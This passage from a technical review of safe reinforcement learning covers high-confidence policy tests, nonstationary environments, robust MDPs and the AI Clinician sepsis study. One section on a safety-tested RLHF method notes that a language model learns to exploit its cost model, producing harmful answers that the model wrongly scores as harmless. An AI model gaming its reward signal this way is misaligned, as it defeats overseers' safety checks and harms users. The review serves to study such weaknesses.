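| Concentration inequality | none | at least 95% at any sample size | never |
| Student's t | the average is normally distributed | approximate | rarely in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap | resampling reproduces the real variation of the average | approximate | about 5% at every sample size |

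In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Thomas repeated the comparison with a million trials and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The researchers call the method "semi-safe" when it uses either approximation.

The long upper tail makes the t-test conservative, because a sample without the rare large values gives too low an estimate. That helps with a lower bound on return, but it is dangerous with an upper bound on cost, where the missing values are the high-cost episodes. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses the t-test to put an upper bound on the expected number of safety violations. Its algorithm also tests candidates one after another on the same held-out data until one passes, which brings back the problem the split was meant to avoid. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on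 a cart, the expected cost still fell steadily as the policy improved, but the paper reports only five runs per setting.

### What replaces containment

The concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the returns' distribution, but its guarantee still depends on how the log came about.

- The episodes must be independent. One customer's visits may affect each other, because they belong to the same episode, but one customer must not affect another.
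- The environment must be the same during logging and after deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is otherwise only approximate, and Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, call the assumption typically false in digital marketing.
- The company must know how likely the baseline was to take each logged action. This fails if the staff's choices depended on something that the log leaves out.
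- The baseline must sometimes have taken every action that the candidate would take.

An error in the action probabilities compounds over an episode. Suppose the baseline chose *new* 25% of the time but the company recorded 20%. The average weight per choice is 0.25 · 4 + 0.75 · 0.25 = 1.19, when it should be 1. Over three choices the average weight is 1.67, so a candidate that earns the same in every episode would look 67% better than it is. More episodes would make the company more confident in this figure without correcting it.

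Actions the baseline never took do less harm, because the lower bound still holds. The log contains no episodes with these actions, so they contribute nothing to the estimate, as if they had returned zero. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is too low, which makes the candidate less likely to pass.

Corrupted episodes, whether from faulty recording or deliberate tampering, also void the guarantee.

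### Measured errors and data needs

On Mountain Car, the method with the concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 episodes. It found an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The bootstrap needed the least data. It could certify improvements after as few as 50 episodes in a version that repeatedly improves the policy and collects new episodes.

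Thomas and colleagues measured how often this repeated version accepted a policy below the floor. This never happened in a small gridworld or a digital marketing problem, and the rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car, against an allowed 5%. The marketing result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials, which would show no errors about 60% of the time even if the true error rate were 5%. The rates are probably low partly because the search mostly found real improvements, so the test had few bad candidates to accept by mistake.

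In all these experiments, the method used an estimate of the initial policy's return as the floor and treated that estimate as exact. If the estimate is too low, a policy can exceed the floor and still perform worse than the initial policy.

Repeating the procedure increases the risk of accepting at least one bad policy. The 2015 paper bounded this risk at 2δ over k rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the risk can be up to 50% after ten rounds, and after twenty the bound reaches 100% and gives no guarantee. The version used in the experiments also reused old test episodes, whose earlier results had influenced the choice of later candidates. Thomas and colleagues accepted this small dependence to get a larger test set.

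The companion paper better shows how much data is needed to certify a small improvement. Adobe, where the researchers worked, trained a simulator on records from a large company's website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user. The baseline earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new policy earned 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With the concentration inequality, certifying any improvement at 95% confidence took 2 million episodes, and the lower bound was then only 0.077 clicks per user. With 5 million episodes, the bound rose to 0.0803.

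Thomas's dissertation reports a much smaller data requirement for a digital marketing problem. The method weights each reward using only the choices made up to that point, which reduces the variance of the estimate. From 100,000 episodes, it certified a click rate of at least 0.447% for the new policy, compared with an observed 0.432% for the baseline. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%.

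In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied the three bounds to real logs from two banks. Each bank had shown offers at random to some of its customers, so the action probabilities were known for about 20,000 interactions at one bank and 250,000 at the other. The bootstrap again gave the highest bounds and the concentration inequality the lowest. The researchers did not report deploying the new policies, so there is no measured error rate. The companion paper's marketing test used a fixed simulator to produce both the log and the true returns, which ruled out drift.

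### Intervals from learned models

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, reintroduced a transition model to reduce the data needed. Their method resamples whole episodes from the log with replacement, fits a model to them and simulates the candidate policy in that model. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes as its lower bound the value that 95% of the simulated returns exceed. The method works even if the candidate policy is deterministic. Importance sampling does poorly in that case because a single mismatch with the logged actions reduces an episode's weight to zero.

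A model can be wrong because the log has no data for some state-action pairs, so the analyst has to guess what happens after them. In Mountain Car, Hanna and colleagues assumed that the car stays where it is after any such pair. This guess is pessimistic because every step before the goal gives a reward of −1, so it lowers the bound without endangering the guarantee.

Misspecification is a worse problem because the bootstrap measures only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. As data accumulate, the confidence interval narrows around a wrong value.

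Suppose the model overestimates the candidate's return by 0.2, and the estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2/√n for n episodes. The table shows how often a nominal 95% lower bound would exceed the true return.

| Episodes | Standard deviation | Chance that the bound is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 64% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 99% |

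If the model instead underestimated the return by 0.2, the error rate at 100 episodes would be 0.4%, and it would keep falling.

Hanna and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, where a moving point has to avoid cliffs on its way to a goal. The true motion is linear with random noise. They fitted one model of the correct linear form and one that used squares and cubes of each variable but left out the variable itself. The second model's bound quickly settled at a value that was too low. The error rate stayed close to the allowed 5% only because the bias happened to be downward, and they point out that an upward bias would make the method unsafe. They also derived a limit on the size of the bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

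Their second method keeps importance weights and uses the model only to reduce variance. It computes a correction from the model's values and subtracts it from the weighted estimate. The correction averages to zero even if the model is wrong, so the estimate approaches the true return as data accumulate. With the wrong model in CliffWorld, however, the method did worse than importance weighting alone until the dataset was fairly large.

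Hanna and colleagues recommend the second method when the model's quality is unknown, and a concentration inequality when safety needs a strict guarantee and there is enough data. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) proved that bootstrap intervals of this general kind are correct if the dataset is large enough and sufficiently covers the relevant states and actions. They acknowledge that these conditions often fail in practice.

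### The same test for language models

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the test to measures other than return. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behavior, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and the probability that the algorithm returns a solution with g above zero must be at most δ. They call such algorithms Seldonian. In one example, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, and g was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the original treatment. In 200 trials, it never chose a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar.

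Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. The researchers trained two such scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

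1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train the language model to maximize the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold.
3. Let the trained model answer the prompts in the safety set, and score the answers with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost with Student's t-test. Release the model if the bound is below the threshold, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

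The test doesn't need importance weights because a language model can answer stored prompts before release. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable with the 4,000 prompts in the main experiments' safety set.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, the procedure returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. However, the trials resampled the same data and were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the training step produced models with low cost scores, but not that the test would reject an unsafe one.

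In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar cost limit but no safety test. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and ran one trial at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12. Their method met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4-class model judged their method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on the cost model, but it only compares the two methods, so it doesn't establish that either is safe.

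"Safe" in the theorem means that the average score from the learned cost model is below the threshold. If the cost model does not detect some kind of harm, the safety test won't either, even with a larger safety set. Training makes such errors more likely to matter, because the language model learns to produce whatever the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful answers scored wrongly. The average can also be low despite rare disasters. If 99 answers score −5 and one scores +100, the average is still −3.95.

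The threshold has no fixed meaning. The cost model learns only from comparisons, and the probability it assigns to one answer being more harmful than another depends on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged but change an average of −5 to +5. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out, so nothing in their training objective makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless.

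The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety set. Suppose a model's answers score −5 on average for ordinary prompts and +20 for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If such prompts make up 2% of the safety set, the average is −4.5 and the model can pass easily. But the average rises above zero once they make up more than 20% of real use. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection, and leave this problem to future work.

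## Slow change in the environment

A test on logged episodes evaluates a new policy for the environment that produced the log. By the time the policy is deployed, customers' interests, a patient's response to insulin or the friction in a motor may have changed. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, adapted the high-confidence test to environments that drift and measured how often a test that ignores drift gives the wrong result.

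### Safety in a future episode

They treat the environment as a series of Markov decision processes, one for each episode. The transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed during an episode and can change before the next. Let ρ(π, i) be the expected return of policy π in episode i. After k episodes, the algorithm chooses a policy π to run j episodes later, and the choice is safe if

ρ(π, k + j) ≥ ρ(π_B, k + j).

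The algorithm must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ. Both returns are future returns, so the company has to forecast its baseline's return too, even if it measured the past return exactly. If returns are falling everywhere, a safe policy may earn less than the baseline did last year, as long as the baseline would now earn no more than the new policy.

No useful algorithm can meet this requirement if the environment can change arbitrarily. Suppose two environments behave identically for k episodes, and then *new* always succeeds in one and always fails in the other. The records of the first k episodes are the same, so an algorithm switches to *new* with the same probability in both. Every switch in the second environment is a loss, so an algorithm that has to be safe in both can switch with probability at most δ, whatever the records show.

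### How far returns can move

An obvious remedy is to assume a speed limit on the model. Suppose that between consecutive episodes each next-state distribution moves by an L1 distance of at most ε_P, and each expected reward changes by at most ε_R. Chandak and colleagues prove that the return of any policy then changes per episode by at most

γ·Rmax·ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

The first term again comes from the simulation lemma, applied to two consecutive episodes. With γ = 0.95, Rmax = 1, fixed rewards and ε_P = 0.001, it is 0.95 · 0.001 / 0.0025 = 0.38 points per episode. After 100 episodes the bound allows a change of 38 points, nearly the whole range of possible returns (−20 to 20), even though no transition distribution has moved by more than 0.1.

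Chandak and colleagues support their claim that the bound is tight with an example that sets γ to zero, which removes the transition term and tests only the reward term. The transition term is still close to exact for a single small change. Suppose the earlier machine, which earns 1 point per step, develops a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of breaking down permanently and then losing 1 point per step. That is an L1 change of 0.001, and it lowers the machine's value from 20 to 19.62. Over many episodes the bound becomes loose because it adds up the largest possible change for each one. Lobel and Parr's sharper formula gives a bound of about 19.5 points after 100 episodes instead of 38, which is still half the range.

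Bounding how fast the transition probabilities change is therefore too weak an assumption unless the bound is so tight that the environment hardly changes. Chandak and colleagues instead make an assumption about the returns.

### Fitting a trend and forecasting

One approach is to assume that each policy's return follows a smooth curve over the episodes, plus independent noise with mean zero. The curve is a weighted sum of a few fixed functions of the episode number, such as sine and cosine waves. The weights are unknown and can differ between policies. A test that assumes no change corresponds to the special case in which the curve is a horizontal line.

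Comparing past averages and forecasting the next episode can favor different policies even when the trend is simple. Suppose *new* succeeded 80% of the time at the start of a log of 100 episodes and its success rate fell steadily to 60% by the end, while *old* succeeded 65% of the time throughout. The average for *new* is 70%, five percentage points above *old*. A line fitted to the results for *new* forecasts about 60% for the next episode, five points below *old*.

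The algorithm, SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings), keeps the split log and safety test of the earlier high-confidence method but bounds a forecast instead of an average. For each candidate policy, it works as follows.

1. Use importance sampling to estimate what the policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit the smooth curve to these estimates by least squares, and extend it to the next few episodes.
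3. Compute a confidence interval for the forecast with the wild bootstrap, described below.

The candidate is the policy with the highest lower bound on the search set. SPIN deploys it if its lower bound on the test set is higher than the baseline's upper bound. Each of these two bounds has an error probability of δ/2. SPIN repeats the procedure after a few more episodes.

The new part is the wild bootstrap, which keeps the episodes in order and changes only the errors around the fitted trend. An ordinary bootstrap would scramble the trend because it draws whole episodes at random. Suppose the estimated returns in three episodes are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80. The best straight line passes through 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and forecasts 0.90 for the fourth episode. The errors from this line are −0.05, +0.10 and −0.05. The wild bootstrap reverses the sign of each error with probability one half. If it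 reverses the first two, the artificial returns are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80, and a line fitted to them forecasts 0.77.

SPIN repeats this 500 times in the safety test. It scales each difference between an artificial forecast and the original one by its estimated standard error, then uses the spread of the results to set the interval. Each error stays with its own episode because some episodes are much noisier than others. The noise varies because importance weights can be very large and different policies may have produced different parts of the log.

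Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the number of episodes grows, but not that it reaches that level with any particular number of episodes. SPIN also reuses old test episodes, as Thomas and colleagues did.

### A recommender and a simulated patient

The first experiment used an artificial recommender system in which a user's interest in each product rose and fell with the seasons. The baseline recommended products in proportion to their initial rewards. At each of four drift speeds, the researchers ran every algorithm with 1,000 random settings, 10 times per setting, and reported the average of all runs instead of the best. The permitted rate of safety violations was 5%. Improvements over the baseline are on a normalized scale.

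| Drift speed | Violations, test assuming no change | Violations, SPIN | Violations, forecasting with no safety test | Improvement, test assuming no change | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

With no drift, both tests were safe, but SPIN gained less because it allowed for a trend that wasn't there. With drift, the test that assumed no change exceeded its 5% limit by a factor of two to four, while SPIN was much safer and improved more on the baseline. The third column of violations comes from a version that forecast returns and deployed the best-looking candidate without testing it. This version chose a policy worse than the baseline more than a third of the time, so most of SPIN's safety came from the interval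 and the test.

SPIN's violation rate still exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds, which is unlikely to be due to chance with this many runs. Other possible explanations are that the interval is approximate, the test data were partly reused, and the researchers deliberately included curves too simple to follow the true trend. The rates changed little when they varied the design. Using a quarter of the data for the test lowered the violation rates to 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.4% at speeds 1 to 3, but also lowered the improvement because fewer candidates passed.

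The second experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day for a simulated patient. The policy uses two adjustable numbers to set the insulin dose before a meal from the patient's blood sugar and the size of the meal. In the baseline policy, these numbers are close to their best values for the first day. The researchers made the patient's body drift back and forth between two configurations that differ in properties such as insulin sensitivity. This is a harder test for SPIN because blood sugar follows nonlinear equations, so the returns may not exactly follow any curve that SPIN can fit.

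The test that assumed no change again exceeded the 5% limit under drift, while SPIN stayed near it. The average gains were similar. The older test sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but then lost the advantage by deploying worse ones. The violation rates are less certain here than in the recommender experiment because the researchers could not compute a policy's exact return in the simulator. They instead compared the average observed return of the newly deployed policies with that of the baseline, and a few good policies can offset a bad one in such an average.

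Both experiments were simulations, and Chandak and colleagues warn that drift in the physical world may look different from the drift they programmed.

### Why slow drift did more harm

In the recommender experiment, the violation rate of the test that ignores drift unexpectedly fell as the drift got faster, from 19.8% at speed 1 to 11.9% at speed 3. Chandak and colleagues explain this by the width of the confidence interval. Fast drift makes the returns in the log vary widely. The test treats this variation as noise, so its interval widens, few candidates pass, and the company keeps its baseline. Slow drift adds little variation, so the interval stays narrow around an average that is already out of date.

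Suppose a candidate appears to gain 0.05 over 400 episodes. If the returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.02, so the gain is 2.5 standard errors and the candidate passes a 95% test. If faster drift doubles the standard deviation, the same gain is only 1.25 standard errors, and the candidate fails. Faster drift gives the test no better information, but the test does less harm because it accepts fewer candidates. The table's improvement column is consistent with this explanation, as it shows almost no gain from the test at speeds 2 and 3.

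The researchers conclude that slow changes can be more "deceptive" than fast ones. The experiment supports this for the speeds they tried, but the pattern can't hold for arbitrarily slow changes, because there were no violations at speed 0. The most dangerous speed is somewhere in between, slow enough that the drift goes unnoticed in the log but fast enough to reverse the ranking of two policies before the next update. That speed depends on how noisy the returns are and how often the company updates its policy.

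### Jumps and self-inflicted change

SPIN assumes a smooth trend instead of a fixed environment, and its guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong. Damage, new sensors or a different task can make a robot's returns jump. If *new* has succeeded 80% of the time for 500 episodes and drops to 55% in the next, the fitted curve is flat, the interval is narrow and the forecast is wrong. A statistical test of how well the curve fits the past can catch a poor choice of curve, but it can't detect a jump that hasn't happened yet. The curve also has a fixed number of terms, and it must fit the whole history with them, however long that becomes. It can keep fitting a seasonal pattern, but it eventually fails to fit a trend that wanders without repeating.

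The smoothness assumption is also hard to check against what a company knows about its environment. NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer had no good intuition for what smooth returns imply about transitions and rewards, and another asked how many real problems would satisfy the assumption. Chandak lists the first reviewer's issue as an open question in a blog post also titled *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*.

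*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) allows rewards to jump at known times, such as the start of each week, but requires them to stay fixed in between. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) assumes a smooth trend in the probability that a return falls below each possible level, so a company can forecast how often single runs will go badly as well as the average return.

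SPIN also assumes that the company's own actions don't affect the change. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, show how this assumption can fail, using the example of a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns 8 points and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the rewards for both from the next day on. Suppose each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1%. A robot that always runs earns less than 8 points a day from the 24th day, and by the 48th day its total is lower than if it had always walked.

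Running every day would pass SPIN's safety test. On any given day, running earns more than walking would with the motors in the same condition. The definition of safety compares the two policies in the same future episode, so the wear lowers both returns and does not count against running. Even a perfect forecast would not reveal the loss, because the test does not account for the condition the motors would have been in if the robot had walked.

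The 2023 paper assumes a fixed rule of change instead of a smooth trend. Under this rule, a policy's current return and the policy the company runs today are enough to predict the probability distribution of the first policy's return tomorrow. The paper's method, OPEN, estimates the rule from the log using importance weights twice. The first set of weights estimates what the new policy would have earned in each episode. The second corrects for the different amount of wear caused by the policy that ran in the episode before. For example, if the log comes from a robot that mostly runs, the estimated rewards for walking decline through the log, but they wouldn't decline if the robot walked.

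OPEN then predicts each episode's return from the previous episode's return. The previous return is only a noisy estimate, and noise in a regression's input flattens the fitted slope. If the noise has the same mean square as the true returns, the fitted slope is half the true one, no matter how many episodes there are. To remove this bias, OPEN first predicts each return from the one before it, then uses that prediction as the regression's input instead of the noisy estimate.

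Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations, with 30 trials at each speed of change. Three included wear that depended on use, in a toy robot, a car whose engine weakened and a fleet of air ambulances. The fourth was the drifting diabetes patient. Ignoring the drift led to larger errors the faster the environment changed. A method that assumed outside causes did better, and OPEN did better still, even for the diabetes patient, where the causes were outside. OPEN's estimates could still vary widely when the environment changed quickly. Its forecast also has no confidence bound, so it can serve as a warning that a policy is causing damage but can't by itself provide a guarantee.

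### Transitions that vary inside the set

Robust planning handles some drift without modification. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* considers an opponent who can pick a new model from the uncertainty set at every step, after seeing everything that has happened so far. If the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, the worst changing model is no worse than the worst fixed one. This is because the opponent's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best strategy in which the opponent makes the same choice whenever the same situation recurs.

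In the three-state example, the set based on 100 trials allowed q, the success probability of *new*, to be as low as 0.615, which gave a floor of 2.91. That floor holds even if q changes at every play, as long as it never falls below 0.615. The result also holds for sets that are rectangular only state by state. If such a set is also convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its models), a best policy against a fixed model can serve as a best policy against a changing one.

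Without rectangularity, the floor can fail completely. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one action, where the system earns 1 point whenever it stays in the same state. One model always moves the system to the first state, and the other always moves it to the second. The uncertainty set consists of these two models and all mixtures of them. With γ = 0.9, the worst fixed mixture gives a return of about 4.99, which is the floor computed for fixed models. An opponent who alternates between the two models can make the system change state at every step, which reduces the return to zero even though the true model is always in the set.

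Rectangular sets tolerate movement only inside the set, and nothing guarantees that a set fitted to old data is wide enough, because its radius depends on how many trials the company made, not on how long ago it made them. Suppose the estimate of 0.80 for *new* was exactly right when the data ended, and q has since fallen by 0.01 a month. Each run is short, so q barely changes within it.

| Trials of *new* | L1 radius | Lowest q in the set | Floor | Months until q leaves the set |
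|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.371 | 0.615 | 2.91 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.741 | 3.51 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.781 | 3.70 | 1.9 |

More data raise the guaranteed lower bound, but the bound then holds for less time as the environment changes. With 100 trials, the company keeps *old*, whose robust value is 3.04, but with 1,000 trials it switches to *new*. A year later, q is 0.68 and *new* earns 3.22, a bound failure of 0.29. If *old* still succeeds 70% of the time, it would have earned 3.32, so the switch also causes a baseline loss.

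Recent papers on both kinds of guarantee still often assume that the true model does not change. Galesloot and colleagues define safe improvement by a policy's return in one true model. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes a planner that keeps a shrinking list of the types of threat that could be at each place in a network. Once only one type is left for each place, its robust plan is the same as an ordinary plan for those types. This removes unnecessary caution if the threats stay the same. But the lists can only shrink, so the planner would have no protection against a threat that changed into a type it had already ruled out.

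### Widening the set on purpose

A planner can make the uncertainty set grow with time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes that the agent knows today's model exactly and knows a limit on how fast the model can change. The model t steps from now then lies in a ball around today's, with a radius of t times the limit. The distance between models also depends on how far apart the next states are, so a small shift in where a glider ends up counts for less than a large one. The paper's algorithm searches a tree of possible futures, choosing the best action for the agent and the worst model in the ball for the environment.

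The search limits how far each future model can be from today's model, but not how far it can be from the model one step earlier. It therefore includes some sudden reversals that the speed limit forbids, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary, but the balls still contain every permitted path of change. Because the search has to stop at some depth and use a rough estimate of the value from there on, its result is not a guaranteed lower bound.

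The same idea works for a company that has only an estimate of the model. If q can fall by at most 0.01 a month, the company can add 0.02 to the L1 radius for every month since the data ended. For the set with 1,000 trials, allowing for a year of drift raises the radius from 0.117 to 0.357 and lowers the floor from 3.51 to 2.94. This floor is below the robust value of *old*, so if only *new* can drift, the company doesn't switch. One year of possible drift cancels nearly all the benefit of the 900 extra trials. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on how fast q can fall, which the old data can't confirm for later months.

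Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, widen the set for another reason. Their agent keeps learning while it acts, and it plans for the most favorable model in the set, which leads it to try actions that might turn out well. To cope with drift, it estimates the model from only the last W steps, but the paper shows that discarding older data is not enough.

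Their example has two states. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and the other keeps it in place, and the environment occasionally swaps the two actions' effects. Suppose W is 400 steps, the swaps come every 100 steps, and the agent switches actions at unlucky moments, so it nearly always picks the one that currently keeps it in place. In the first state, it has moved once in 101 tries of one action and never in 99 tries of the other. It concludes that getting from one state to the other takes about 100 steps, though it could have crossed in a single step at any time. The estimate averages two models and resembles neither, and the usual confidence ball around it excludes both.

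Confidence widening adds a constant η to the L1 radius for every state and action, so that the set includes models in which the agent can move between states reasonably quickly. If the current model is inside the widened set, the standard argument for a fixed environment limits the agent's losses. If it is outside, the environment must have changed substantially during the window. The proof allows this to happen some of the time, because Cheung and colleagues assume a budget for the total change over all T steps, which limits how often it can occur.

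For two states, two actions, a million steps and budgets of 1 each for rewards and transitions, the formulas give a window of about 3,900 steps and an η of about 0.09. The total loss over T steps, relative to the best long-run average reward under each step's model, grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average loss per step shrinks as T grows if the budgets stay fixed. A second algorithm achieves the same rate without being given the budgets. It tries different windows and values of η in successive blocks of time and favors those that yield more reward. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the longer version of the paper, shows that some inventory problems have enough structure to make widening unnecessary.

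This result bounds the total loss over a long period in which the agent keeps collecting data and can correct its mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that any single policy will achieve a minimum return or match a baseline. Widening the set can raise the value estimates of an optimistic agent, which assumes the best model in the set, but it can lower those of a robust planner, which assumes the worst. A company that must choose one policy from old records can also add η to its radii, but it will have no later data to check whether η was large enough.

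## Sepsis treatment and hidden variables

Records can mislead even when the environment never changes, if the people who made the old decisions knew something they did not write down. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether to give a treatment to every patient with some illness. Half the patients have a mild form and half a severe one. Doctors can tell the two apart at the bedside, but the records don't include severity.

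| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with treatment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Chance of recovery without treatment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Share the doctors treat | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The doctors achieve a recovery rate of 0.685, which is better than treating everyone or no one, because they mostly give each patient the right option. Nine in ten of the patients they treat are mild cases, so the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.84. An analyst who has only the records will estimate that treating everyone would also give a recovery rate of 0.84. If the hospital adopts that policy, the recovery rate will fall from 0.685 to 0.60.

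More data only narrows the 95% confidence interval around 0.84, from about ±0.07 with 100 treated patients to ±0.007 with 10,000. Importance sampling also gives 0.84, because the records show that doctors treat half of all patients, so every treated patient gets the same weight of 2. If the records included severity, the weights would be 1/0.9 for mild cases and 1/0.1 for severe ones, and the weighted average would be the correct 0.60.

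Baseline bootstrapping fails here too, because both options have enough visits that SPIBB does not copy the baseline. Even copying wouldn't fully protect the hospital. An algorithm that can't see severity can only match the recorded frequency by treating a random half of the patients, which yields 0.625. To keep the 0.685, the hospital has to leave the decision with the doctors.

In this example, severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the decision and the outcome. No statistical test on the records can rule out a hidden confounder.

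### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the right balance between the two. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn that balance from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital.

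1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Group similar steps into 750 clusters, which serve as the states.
3. Divide the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 actions.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. Survival earns 100 points and death costs 100.
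5. Compute the best policy for this nominal model.

The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, each from a random selection of the data. They scored each version on the remaining patients with a form of importance sampling, used the bootstrap to get a confidence bound, and kept the version with the highest 95% lower bound. Once they had built enough versions, that lower bound was consistently above the 95% upper bound for the human clinicians. On a second database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the human clinicians.

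This evaluation is the high-confidence test from earlier with weaker safeguards. The researchers used the same patients to choose among 500 candidates and to compute the bound, although the second database partly makes up for that. More seriously, they didn't know the doctors' action probabilities and had to estimate them from the recorded variables. When they repeated the comparison with 500 other estimates of those probabilities, the AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

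The estimate of 84.5 is also suspiciously high. The discount factor was 0.99 and the training records averaged about 14 steps, so a typical survivor contributes about 87 points. An average of 84.5 implies that fewer than 2% of patients would die. The same conversion gives a death rate of about 17% under the doctors' treatment, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital. Adjusting two treatments is very unlikely to prevent nearly all of these deaths. A few surviving patients with very large weights could produce an estimate this high.

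### Critics and a reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 versions, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. They blamed importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy under evaluation. A very sick patient who died despite full treatment therefore lowers the doctors' score but has little effect on the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

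Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the no-drug policy's score was biased, because it came only from patients who received no drugs, and they were the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score, because a bias toward untreated patients would have led it to recommend no treatment. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time in the second database, where doctors gave them 17% of the time. This answers the simplest version of the criticism well, but a hidden variable can favor any action, and in the hospital example it favored treatment.

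Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already measured how little of the data such an evaluation uses. Their team, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, learned a similar policy from the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 actions. They then counted the test patients whose treatment matched a policy at every step.

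| Policy | Matching patients | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| All test patients, for comparison | 3,855 | 13 |

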